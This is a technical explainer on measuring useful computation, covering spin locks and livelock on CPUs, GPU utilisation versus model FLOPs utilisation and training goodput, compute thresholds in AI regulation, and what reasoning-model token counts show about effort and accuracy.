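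The two detectors would fail on different programs. Li and colleagues' circuit would miss a spinning loop that counts its attempts in a register, but Wells and colleagues' rule would catch it because the loop stores almost nothing. A program that tests whether a number is prime by repeated division can work almost entirely in registers. The store-counting rule would flag this useful work as a spin, whereas the register buffer would show the program's state changing. An occasional false alarm matters little here, since a productive virtual processor only loses the rest of its turn. It would matter more if an engineer used the detector to measure useful work.

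### Contention and preempted lock holders

Ordinary servers can also spin for a lock whose holder is not running. When runnable threads outnumber processors, the operating system has to preempt threads, taking them off the processor so that others can run. It may preempt a thread that holds a lock and replace it with one that needs the same lock. The new thread then spins for its whole turn, because the holder cannot release the lock until it runs again.

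In *Decoupling Contention Management from Scheduling* (2010), Johnson, Stoica and colleagues measured how much processor time spinning wastes. They ran a telecommunications database on a machine that could run 64 threads at once, and modified the code to distinguish true contention, where the thread holding the lock is running, from spinning behind a lock holder that has been preempted. At the server's peak performance, true contention took less than 10% of processor time. Once more than 64 threads were active, spinning behind preempted holders quickly dominated and wasted up to 85% of processor time.

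A manager could not have detected this collapse from utilisation, which would have stayed at 100% while the machine lost most of its useful capacity.

The two kinds of spinning also need different remedies. Programmers can reduce contention by holding a lock for less time or by splitting it into several locks that each protect part of the data. These changes would do little when the thread holding the lock has been preempted. In that case, it is better to have fewer threads competing for the processors.

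Switching to a lock that blocks was not enough on this machine. Performance with the standard Solaris lock, which spins and then blocks, began to fall at about 37 threads, well before the machine was full. So many threads were going to sleep that nearly every transfer of the lock required the operating system to switch threads. Johnson and colleagues instead kept the spin locks and limited the number of active threads. When too many were active, their software put some of the spinning threads to sleep and woke them when the load dropped or after roughly one scheduling turn. The system kept 85% of its peak performance with twice as many runnable threads as the machine could run at once.

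### Livelock

A program is in livelock if its threads all keep running but none makes progress. Suppose thread 1 holds lock A and spins for lock B, while thread 2 holds B and spins for A. Neither can continue, so neither will ever release its lock. Both processors show 100% utilisation while throughput is zero. If the threads blocked instead of spinning, programmers would call the result a deadlock, and the same mistake would leave both processors idle.

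A single lock can stop a program if its threads have different priorities. Microsoft (2025) describes a low-priority thread that loses the processor while holding a spin lock. A high-priority thread then spins while waiting for the lock, and if no other processor is free, the low-priority thread never runs to release it.

Li and colleagues extended their spin detector to find livelock. It reports livelock when every thread in a group is spinning at once and the operating system has ruled out any outside event, such as data arriving from a disk, that could release one of them. In simulation, the detector found the livelock in groups of 2 to 16 threads that each waited for another's lock, and it raised no false alarm when threads were merely competing for one lock.

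A system can also stop making progress without any thread spinning. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, describe this problem in computers that receive data over a network. The data arrive in packets, and each arrival can trigger an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and deal with the packet at once. MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions for Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* explains how this leads to receive livelock:

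1. Packets arrive so fast that the processor spends nearly all its time on interrupts, which move packets from the network card into a queue.
2. The thread that should process the queue gets little or no time, because interrupts take priority over it.
3. The queue fills up, and the interrupt code has to discard most or all of the new packets.

In the extreme case, no packets reach the program that needs them, although the processor is fully busy. Neither spin detector would probably detect this, because the interrupt code handles new data each time and keeps changing memory. Useful IPC would count the interrupt code's instructions as useful even though no packets are delivered.

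The remedy is to turn off the interrupts when the load is high and have a thread poll the network card, checking it repeatedly for new packets. The system can then finish processing some packets before it accepts more, so it may get more done than if it responded to each arrival.

### When spinning is the better choice

Spinning makes sense when the wait is likely to be shorter than the time it takes to sleep and wake up. On the server that Falsafi and colleagues tested, putting a thread to sleep took about 2,100 cycles and getting it running again took at least 7,000. If the lock will be free in 500 cycles, a waiting thread loses far less time by spinning than by sleeping. Even if each thread holds the lock for 10,000 cycles, a 7,000-cycle wake-up adds 70% to the time each turn takes.

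Intel's *Spin Locks Considered Harmful, and How to Write Them When We Must* (2022) recommends spin locks only when a thread should need very few passes through the loop, or when it is important to keep the processor awake. Both situations are more common in operating systems and device drivers than in application programs. During a long sleep, a processor enters a deeper power-saving state and takes longer to wake, so a program that must respond to network traffic within microseconds may reserve a processor for polling. That processor normally shows 100% utilisation however much traffic arrives.

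Spinning can save energy. Falsafi and colleagues compared two versions of a test program that updated a shared list. The version with a spin lock drew 50% more power than the one with a standard blocking lock, but completed about twice as many operations. They report that it did 25% more work per unit of energy. Judging the locks by power alone would have favoured the blocking lock, which used more energy per operation.

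The researchers tried six types of lock in 2,084 combinations of thread count, number of locks and time spent holding a lock. In 85% of them, the lock with the highest throughput also did the most work per unit of energy. They then replaced the standard locks in six widely used data-storage programs with either a spin lock or an improved blocking lock that spins for longer before it sleeps. Throughput rose by 31% on average, and work per unit of energy by 33%.

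But the spin lock performed very badly when there were more threads than processors. In a test of the MySQL database with its data in memory, throughput fell to about 1% of its level with the standard lock. This spin lock served threads in the order they arrived, so if the next thread in line was not running, the threads behind it had to wait too. The improved blocking lock avoided the collapse, but under heavy contention a few threads could wait much longer than before.

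The energy comparison could turn out differently on newer processors. Falsafi and colleagues found no low-overhead way for an ordinary program to pause a processor until a memory location changed, and said their conclusion might need revisiting if hardware provided one. Intel's 2022 guidance recommends newer instructions, including UMWAIT, for such waits. While a thread waits this way, the operating system still counts its processor as busy, even though the thread completes almost no instructions.

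### Finding spinning on a real server

Standard processors have no counter for useful IPC, so engineers must combine several kinds of evidence. The best first step is to measure throughput at different thread counts. If throughput levels off or falls as threads are added, while processor time per request keeps rising, the threads may be spinning. But slower memory access and shared cores can produce the same pattern, so the next step is to find which code is using the processor time.

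A profiler can tell a spinning processor from a working one by regularly recording which instruction each processor is executing. If a large share of these samples falls in lock functions, the processors are spending much of their time waiting or managing the wait. Falsafi and colleagues found that the SQLite database, serving 64 connections with standard blocking locks, spent over 40% of its processor time in the Linux kernel's spin lock function. The database's threads slept as intended, but the kernel code that put them to sleep and woke them used its own spin lock. With an improved blocking lock, that share fell to 4%.

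Profilers can miss spinning in code that doesn't use a lock library, because a loop that waits for an ordinary variable to change appears under the name of the function that contains it. If a few neighbouring instructions account for most of the samples, an engineer can read them to see whether the loop only tests a value and jumps back.

Lock statistics can then show which lock is responsible. The Lockmeter tool, which Bryant and Hawkes described in 2000, recorded the following for each spin lock in the Linux kernel:

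- the share of time for which a thread held the lock
- the share of attempts that found the lock taken
- the average and maximum time for which threads held it
- the average and maximum time that threads spent spinning for it

It also reported figures for each function that requested the lock. If one function holds a lock for a long time, the programmer can move work out of the locked section of code. If each thread holds the lock only briefly but it is often taken when another thread requests it, splitting the lock may help more. Current versions of Linux include tools that collect similar figures.

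Collecting lock statistics also takes time. Lockmeter replaced a few instructions with a function call each time a thread took a lock, which could change the timing it was measuring. Its designers kept separate counts for each processor to limit this effect. An engineer can check for the effect by comparing throughput with statistics collection on and off.

Reducing the number of runnable threads to the number of processors helps show whether threads are spinning because of contention or because lock holders have been preempted. If throughput rises sharply, preemption was probably causing much of the waiting. If it hardly changes and threads still spend much of their time spinning, they are more likely competing for a lock whose holder is running.

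## Measuring useful work on GPUs and in model training

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and their standard utilisation figure is an even weaker guide to useful work than a CPU's. A program uses a GPU by launching kernels, functions that the GPU runs on many threads at once. NVIDIA's programming reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of a sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. Engineers usually read the figure from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring command.

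This definition does not account for how much of the chip a kernel uses. A GPU is divided into streaming multiprocessors, each of which can run many threads. In *Optimizing Facebook AI Workloads for NVIDIA GPUs*, a set of slides for NVIDIA's own conference, Dankel and Wesolowski (2019) describe a GPU with 80 multiprocessors running a single thread continuously. Utilisation is 100%, although only one multiprocessor in 80, about 1%, is active. An 80-core CPU running one thread would show about 1% because operating systems average utilisation over the cores.

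Facebook's engineers found a milder version of this problem in a real training job. The GPU summary showed good utilisation, but 95% of the active time went on one operation that rearranged data. Each thread was copying a large block of memory by itself. The engineers rewrote the kernel so that each thread wrote a single value, and the whole job ran three times as fast.

### Stricter measures of activity

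Several other measures come closer to useful work. The table lists them roughly in order of strictness.

| Measure | What it counts | What can raise it without useful work |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Time with at least one kernel running | A single thread, or waiting for other GPUs |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of multiprocessors with threads assigned, averaged over time | Threads waiting for memory |
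| Tensor-core activity | Cycles in which the matrix units are working | Recalculating earlier results |
| Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) | Arithmetic the GPUs perform, divided by their peak | Recalculating earlier results |
| Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Arithmetic the model needs at its observed speed, divided by the GPUs' peak | Steps that a failure later wipes out |
| Training goodput | Share of total time spent on new training steps | Slow steps, or steps that don't improve the model |

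NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide considers a multiprocessor active if it has at least one warp, a group of threads that run together, even if that warp is waiting for memory. The guide calls activity of 80% or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and says less than 50% probably indicates ineffective use. Because activity is averaged over time and across multiprocessors, a reading of 20% could mean a fifth of the multiprocessors were active all the time, or all of them were active for a fifth of the time.

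Dankel and Wesolowski also counted the warps on each multiprocessor and reported an average of 8 out of a possible 64. They used a count below 8 to pick out jobs for closer inspection. The warp count would be a poor target, though, because NVIDIA warns that a program limited by arithmetic doesn't necessarily run better with more warps.

Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training a language model. A GPU can fall short of its peak speed even when its tensor cores are nearly always active. In NVIDIA's load test on an A100, tensor-core activity was about 93%, but the GPU performed about 253 trillion operations a second, 81% of its published peak of 312 trillion.

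### Model FLOPs utilisation

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of fractional numbers. MFU starts from the number of tokens a model processes and works out how much arithmetic they required:

MFU = (operations needed per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second for each GPU)

Documentation from the cloud provider CoreWeave cites a rule of thumb from Google's PaLM paper that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about 2 of these operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4.

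Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters trains at 300,000 tokens a second on 64 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second.

- Operations needed per token: 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion
- Operations needed per second: 42 billion × 300,000 = 1.26 × 10^16
- Combined peak: 64 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^16
- MFU: 1.26 ÷ 6.4 = about 20%

According to CoreWeave, well-tuned training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, reaches an MFU of about 40% in published large runs. A dense model at 20% may therefore be able to train about twice as fast. Baviskar (2025), in *GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric*, describes a customer's training job that had 100% GPU utilisation but an MFU of about 20%. Combining several small kernels into larger ones and changing how the GPUs divided the model raised MFU to 38%. Baviskar also claims a fourfold speed-up, but on the same model and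 GPUs, that rise in MFU would make training only 1.9 times as fast. The post comes from a company that sells GPU infrastructure, and it illustrates the gap between GPU utilisation and MFU better than it shows how much a typical job could gain.

Unlike MFU, HFU counts recalculated operations. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the GPUs perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. In the example, HFU would be 26% and MFU would still be 20%.

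This recalculation can be worthwhile when memory is short. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, found it unnecessary on their cluster at Samsung SDS, where training used only 82 of each GPU's 275 gigabytes of memory. Turning it off raised throughput from 33,000 to 53,000 tokens a second, which is a 60% increase in MFU. HFU would rise by only about 20% if the program had been repeating the whole forward pass, because HFU also counts the repeated arithmetic.

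MFU figures from different sources may not be comparable. GPU datasheets often list a second peak, twice as high, that applies only when many of the numbers are zero, and dividing by it halves the MFU. The 6-operation rule also leaves out some of the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and this omission matters more for long texts.

A higher MFU does not always mean a better use of the GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. CoreWeave says that models with many small experts have much lower MFU than dense models of similar size, because sending tokens to the right experts takes time. But if such a model needs only a third of the arithmetic to reach the same quality as a dense model, it can train faster despite its lower MFU.

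### Time lost outside the training steps

MFU describes the training steps and omits the time a job spends starting up, saving its progress or recovering from failures. If the 64-GPU job loses 10% of its time to failures and repeated steps, its useful share of peak capacity is 19.7% × 0.9, or about 18%. This assumes the 300,000 tokens a second is the rate while training is running normally. An average over the whole job would already include the stoppages, so multiplying by 0.9 would count them twice.

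Engineers call the productive share of a job's total time its training goodput or effective training time. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, measured it at Meta. One typical job on 128 GPUs lasted 151.5 minutes and spent them as follows:

- 90 minutes training on new data
- 30 minutes compiling the model into efficient GPU code
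- 15 minutes setting up the training program
- 6 minutes waiting for the scheduler to assign GPUs
- about 9 minutes on repeated or blocked training and on shutting down

Even at an MFU of 95% during its training steps, the job would have spent only about 60% of its time on new data. The 51 minutes of startup (scheduling, setup and compilation) made up 34% of this job but would be only about 0.2% of a three-week run.

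Meta's largest recommendation jobs had spent only 50–60% of their time on new data. Engineers shortened compilation, saved progress in the background and moved the final packaging of models from GPU machines to ordinary processors. They compared the old and new configurations on six models, deliberately stopping each job twice so that both versions had the same number of failures. Effective training time rose from 59–85% to 80–93%. They ran each configuration only once, on shared clusters, so the result for any single model is uncertain. Across more than 500 models, the average rose from about 80% to above 90% over six months, although the mix of models also changed.

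*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports up to 97% effective training time for a three-month language-model job on 9,600 GPUs. The remaining 3% would still be about 620,000 GPU-hours over 90 days. The system checks machines every few seconds, keeps spare machines ready and stores copies of the job's state in the memory of other machines, so the job can restart without fetching that state over a slow network.

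ByteDance's figures also show why a report on a training job needs both the share of time spent training and the training speed. Engineers kept installing better code during the three-month job, and MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial level. Effective training time doesn't measure this gain, and it fell slightly with each restart to install new code. ByteDance published only relative MFU, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the GPUs' peak throughput went to useful arithmetic.

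Definitions of effective training time vary too. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing (saving a copy of the job's state) and recovery time. The formula has no separate term for scheduling or the first startup. If Meta's engineers had left out all startup and shutdown time, their 128-GPU job would have scored about 92% instead of 59%.

None of these versions measures whether training improves the model. Meta counts a step as productive if it moves forward through new data. Wan and colleagues describe faulty GPUs that return wrong results without reporting an error, and a single wrong value can spread to every GPU in the job. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. Until someone notices the fault, the GPUs keep working through new data, so the time would count as productive. Engineers therefore also track the loss, a measure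 of the model's prediction errors, and test the model on separate tasks.

### GPUs that wait for one another

A GPU can show 100% utilisation while it waits for other GPUs. In most large training jobs, each GPU processes part of the data, and the GPUs then combine their results through a collective operation, such as adding up the parameter adjustments each has calculated. The operation can't finish until every GPU takes part, so a GPU that reaches it early waits inside a communication kernel. Because that kernel is running, the wait counts as utilisation. If one GPU never reaches the operation, the others wait until a timeout ends the job. *Flare* (2025) traces many communication hangs to endless loops inside these kernels, which behave much like threads spinning on a lock.

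Kim and colleagues describe such a hang. Their job had trained normally on 16 GPUs for about five hours when it stopped seven steps before the end of the data. It stayed stuck for three hours without an error message, with 15 of the 16 GPUs at 100% utilisation. The hang took up 48 GPU-hours, more than half of the 85 required for a complete pass through the data.

The cause was a small difference in the amount of data each GPU had received. The program gave every GPU the same number of records, but the records varied in length. After it packed the text into blocks of 2,048 tokens, one GPU had 30,835 blocks and another had 30,888. The GPU with the fewest blocks finished early and began the collective operation that comes before saving a checkpoint. The other 15 were still training and waiting for it to join a different operation, so neither operation could finish.

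A short test run would not have revealed the problem, because it would have stopped before any GPU ran out of data. The engineers fixed it by making every GPU stop at the lowest block count, which discarded less than 0.1% of the tokens.

Power consumption distinguished the hang from normal training. The table gives the levels that Kim and colleagues measured.

| Power per GPU | GPU utilisation | State of the job |
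|---|---|---|
| 940–1,040 watts | 100% on all GPUs | Calculating |
| about 640 watts | 100% on all GPUs | Communicating |
| about 575 watts | 55–100%, uneven | Short of data |
| about 190 watts | 0% on one GPU, 100% on the rest | Hung, or saving a checkpoint |
| about 135 watts | 0% on all GPUs | Idle |

A normal checkpoint looks nearly the same as a hang, but the GPU at 0% is always the one writing the file, and training resumes within about two minutes. The wattages apply only to this hardware, though their order should be similar elsewhere. Power use shows that a GPU is calculating, but unnecessary recalculation and repeated steps use power too, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that "utilization lies, power tells the truth" goes too far.

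The simplest check is whether the job is still completing steps. The Kempner Institute's *Performance Monitoring* handbook calls throughput the most direct measure of progress and recommends recording it at every step. Steps in the Samsung job took about five seconds and checkpoints about two minutes, so an alarm after five minutes without a new step would have saved nearly all of the three hours.

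Hangs are common enough in large clusters to justify such an alarm. Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 in three months at ByteDance, 9.9% of all training incidents. A hung job may write nothing to its logs until the communication library times out, which they say takes 30 or 60 minutes. Their monitoring system looks for signs such as ten minutes without network traffic between machines. It then compares what the program is doing on each machine and removes the group of machines that contains the outliers.

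The GPU at 0% is not necessarily faulty. *SCOUT* (2026) cites four common causes of communication hangs: a program that stalls or takes a different path on one machine, an earlier kernel that never finished, mismatched instructions to the communication library, and faults in the network or hardware. The Samsung hang happened because a program took a different path, so replacing the GPU would not have helped.

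Utilisation is more reliable for finding GPUs that nobody is using. In *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools*, NVIDIA reports reducing idle waste on its own research clusters from about 5.5% to about 1%. It counted a job as idle after an hour without GPU activity, but this method would miss most of the GPUs in a job like Samsung's. NVIDIA plans to switch to a more precise counter of engine activity. This might not help with hangs, because the new counter has almost the same definition as the old one, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *GPU utilization*.

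### Training compute as a proxy for capability

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in its training run. Regulators use it as a proxy for what the model can do, because they need to identify powerful models before anyone has tested them thoroughly.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the text published by ai-act-law.eu. The 64-GPU job in the earlier example would take about 25 years to reach this threshold, while 9,600 GPUs running at the same speed per GPU would take about two months. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

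Recital 111 of the Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after release. The count includes pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning. Developers near the threshold need to know which operations count, because a run that needs 8 × 10^24 operations would perform almost 1.07 × 10^25 if it repeated every forward pass.

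Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*) notes that developers have to plan and reserve computing resources in advance. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that compute can be measured fairly authoritatively and that data-centre operators may be able to verify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a practical, though indirect, proxy for risk that lets regulators intervene early, because the risk of catastrophic failure is hard to assess directly.

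There is also some evidence that more compute produces more capable models when other things stay similar. In the newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he says used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, scored at least as well as this trend predicted. The analysis is informal, covers few models, and assumes that training methods barely improved during those eight months.

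But training methods change, and the capability gained per operation changes with them, as happened with GPT-5. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2025, estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern.

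Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Counting only the compute used in the final training run omits these experiments, so GPT-5 does not show that capable models now take little compute to develop. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how to use more compute productively in post-training.

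A fixed compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more models will exceed the threshold over time. More efficient methods also let developers build equally capable models that stay below it. The California report also argues against such thresholds because models for different media, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute, and because compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

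Developers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model use more computation when it answers, which adds nothing to training compute. Enforcement also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for checking developers' figures in the jurisdictions it examined. The California report suggests that outsiders may be able to verify compute in principle, but regulators have not yet built the means to do so.

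These objections weaken the case for ranking models by training compute more than the case for using it to trigger closer inspection. GPT-5 shows that a model with more training compute isn't necessarily better, but a regulator deciding which models to examine doesn't need an exact ranking. A compute threshold will subject some weak models to unnecessary assessments, and it may let dangerous models below it escape assessment altogether. *Beyond Training* therefore supports thresholds only as an initial screen, and the California report advises against using training compute alone. Regulators who rely on a threshold also need a way to examine capable models below it.

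## Interpreting token counts

Researchers often use the number of tokens a model writes as a measure of its effort on a question. This count matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer and may produce thousands of tokens to reach a single number. Some of those tokens are needed to reach the answer, but others repeat earlier steps or follow up a mistake, much as a processor spinning on a lock uses cycles without making progress.

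### What a token count measures

A token count usually covers both the reasoning and the final answer. Some companies hide the reasoning but report its length, and others hide both. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) left Anthropic's Claude models out of their experiments partly because Anthropic did not report reasoning token counts to users.

The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of computation. A large model usually does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Within one answer, later tokens also take more computation than earlier ones, because the model refers back to everything it has written so far. If the reasoning becomes ten times as long, the computation for referring back grows about a hundredfold.

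The time and energy used per token depend on the hardware, the software and the number of requests a server handles at once. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier measurements of these effects and concludes that "tokens are workload units, not universal compute units".

Prices per token vary even more than token counts. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-v4-flash at its maximum setting averaged 83,585 tokens per question, about 18 times as many as GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Yet its output for the whole test cost $4.70, compared with $28.20 for GPT-5.5, and it was nearly as accurate (82.5% compared with 86%).

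Counts from different models are not strictly comparable either, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may split "unhelpful" into three tokens and another into two. The effect is small for the kind of text in these tests. When Du and colleagues ran several tokenizers on the same model's answers, the totals were within 10% of one another. The effect can be larger between languages. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that the same content can cost more in one language than in another because it takes more tokens.

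### Why harder problems take more tokens

A model does a limited amount of computation on each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many steps in a single token. It can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. Harder problems tend to have more steps, and they also lead to more false starts and checking.

Tomlinson and colleagues worked out how many tokens a language model needs to solve certain problems. One problem, called majority, is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. To answer immediately, the model would have to combine information about every digit in a single step. If it writes a running total instead, each step requires only the last total and the next digit.

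The proof uses a simplified model of a language model. Wherever one cuts the text into an earlier and a later part, only a fixed amount of information can cross the cut at each step: a short summary of the earlier part and a few individual tokens. If the reasoning is too short compared with the input, one can construct two inputs that have different correct answers but give the model identical information at every step. The model then writes the same reasoning and the same answer for both, so one answer must be wrong. The number of reasoning tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

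The same result holds for deciding whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, make a multiple of a given number, and for deciding whether a network contains a route between two points. Some problems need far fewer tokens. For example, if each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to look up, the reasoning only has to be as long as the chain of look-ups, however long the list is.

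Real language models are more complicated than the one in the proof, so Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the three problems at six input sizes, from 5 to 101. They used 500 examples of each problem at each size, and the answer was yes for half of them. With reasoning turned off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to problem size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 did well without reasoning, and with reasoning on, it did not write more as the lists grew.

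This is good evidence that some tokens are necessary, but the models also wrote more than they needed. With its internal reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 still solved the two other problems almost perfectly at the largest size when told to reason in exactly 200 words. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight. Using many tokens did not guarantee success either. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000–9,000 tokens on majority at the largest size, and its accuracy on the larger inputs still fell to about 75%.

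Developers can often set how much a reasoning model writes, which gives a cleaner test of whether extra tokens help. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on OckBench at five effort settings. The last column is average tokens divided by accuracy.

| Effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 1,000 |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 2,100 |
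| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 5,500 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 11,300 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 14,700 |

The model and the questions are the same in every row, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the rise in accuracy. The first 1,300 extra tokens per question added 49 percentage points. Going from medium to extra high used about 8,600 more tokens per question and added 4 points, or eight more correct answers out of 200.

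### Why longer answers are often wrong

At a fixed effort setting, a model's longer answers are usually less accurate than its shorter ones. One explanation is overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped being useful. The extra text may only repeat a correct solution, or it may build on a mistake or an irrelevant detail and lead the model away from a correct solution.

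Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked for a better measure of effort inside the model. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and each layer revises the result of the one before. Chen and colleagues suggest that a token needed little thought if the prediction settled in an early layer and more if it kept changing until late. They call the second kind deep-thinking tokens and identify them as follows:

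1. After each layer, convert the intermediate result into probabilities for the next token, using the same conversion that the model applies after its last layer.
2. Measure how far these probabilities are from the final ones. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.
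4. Count the token as deep-thinking if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the model. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that meet this test. In one example, words such as "and" usually settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late.

The researchers collected 25 answers to each question in three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They sorted the answers into five groups by length and calculated the correlation between length and accuracy across the groups. They did the same for the deep-thinking ratio. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at medium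 effort, the average correlation with accuracy over the four tests was −0.544 for length and 0.828 for the deep-thinking ratio.

Averaged across all eight models and settings, the new measure had a smaller advantage, with a correlation of 0.687 compared with −0.594 for length. Preferring shorter answers would reverse the sign of the length correlation, giving 0.594, not far below the new measure. But longer answers were more accurate on three of the four tests when GPT-OSS-120B ran at low effort, perhaps because the model often stopped too soon at that setting.

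These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each comes from only five averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. The groups also mix easy and hard questions, and Chen and colleagues describe no adjustment for difficulty, so a group of long answers may be inaccurate mainly because it contains more hard questions.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. For each question, it took one majority vote among the longest 24 of 48 answers and another among the shortest 24. Averaged over the four tests, the vote among the shortest answers was right 81.5% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, and the vote among the longest 80.0%. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the figures were 77.9% and 72.9%. The shorter answers did better in all eight comparisons, which is some sign of overthinking,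 but the 1.5-point gap for GPT-OSS-120B is a much smaller effect than a correlation of −0.544 suggests.

The deep-thinking ratio was more useful for choosing answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, a vote among the half of the 48 answers with the highest ratios was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a vote among all 48. It also used about half as many tokens, because the researchers calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each answer and stopped generating the answers with lower ratios. Calculating the ratio requires access to the model's layers, so outsiders cannot use it on models that companies offer only as a service.

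### When length tracks difficulty

The link between length and difficulty is clearest in tests where researchers control the difficulty. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, each at four levels. Between the easiest and hardest levels, GPT-5's average length rose from about 4,200 tokens to 19,900, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Kimi K2's average length rose from about 10,600 tokens to 61,300, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 1.0%. This is not evidence that the extra tokens caused the failures, because the puzzles also became much harder.

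Berdoz and colleagues also examined how the reasoning was organised. They used language models to split the reasoning on solved puzzles into separate claims, such as which number belongs in a cell, and to record which claims followed from which. They then calculated how closely the reasoning focused on the solution, which had almost no correlation with length (−0.05). Longer reasoning mainly contained more checking. The ratio of checking claims to claims that supported the solution had a correlation of 0.53 with length. The extra tokens aren't necessarily wasted, since checking can be worthwhile, but the count alone can't distinguish well-organised reasoning from rambling.

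The method applies only to models that show their reasoning, and when the researchers checked 200 of the recorded steps by hand, only 75.5% were fully correct.

Comparisons between models also mislead if the evaluator treats longer output as a sign of ability. The table shows two models from the same family on OckBench. The larger one has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. The arithmetic row is an estimate based on 2 operations per parameter per token, and it leaves out attention to earlier text.

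| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Average tokens per question | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Estimated arithmetic per question | 2.1 × 10^15 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Output cost of the 200 questions | $3.50 | $12.30 |
| Tokens per correct answer | about 541,000 | about 38,800 |
| Cost per correct answer | about 8 cents | about 9 cents |

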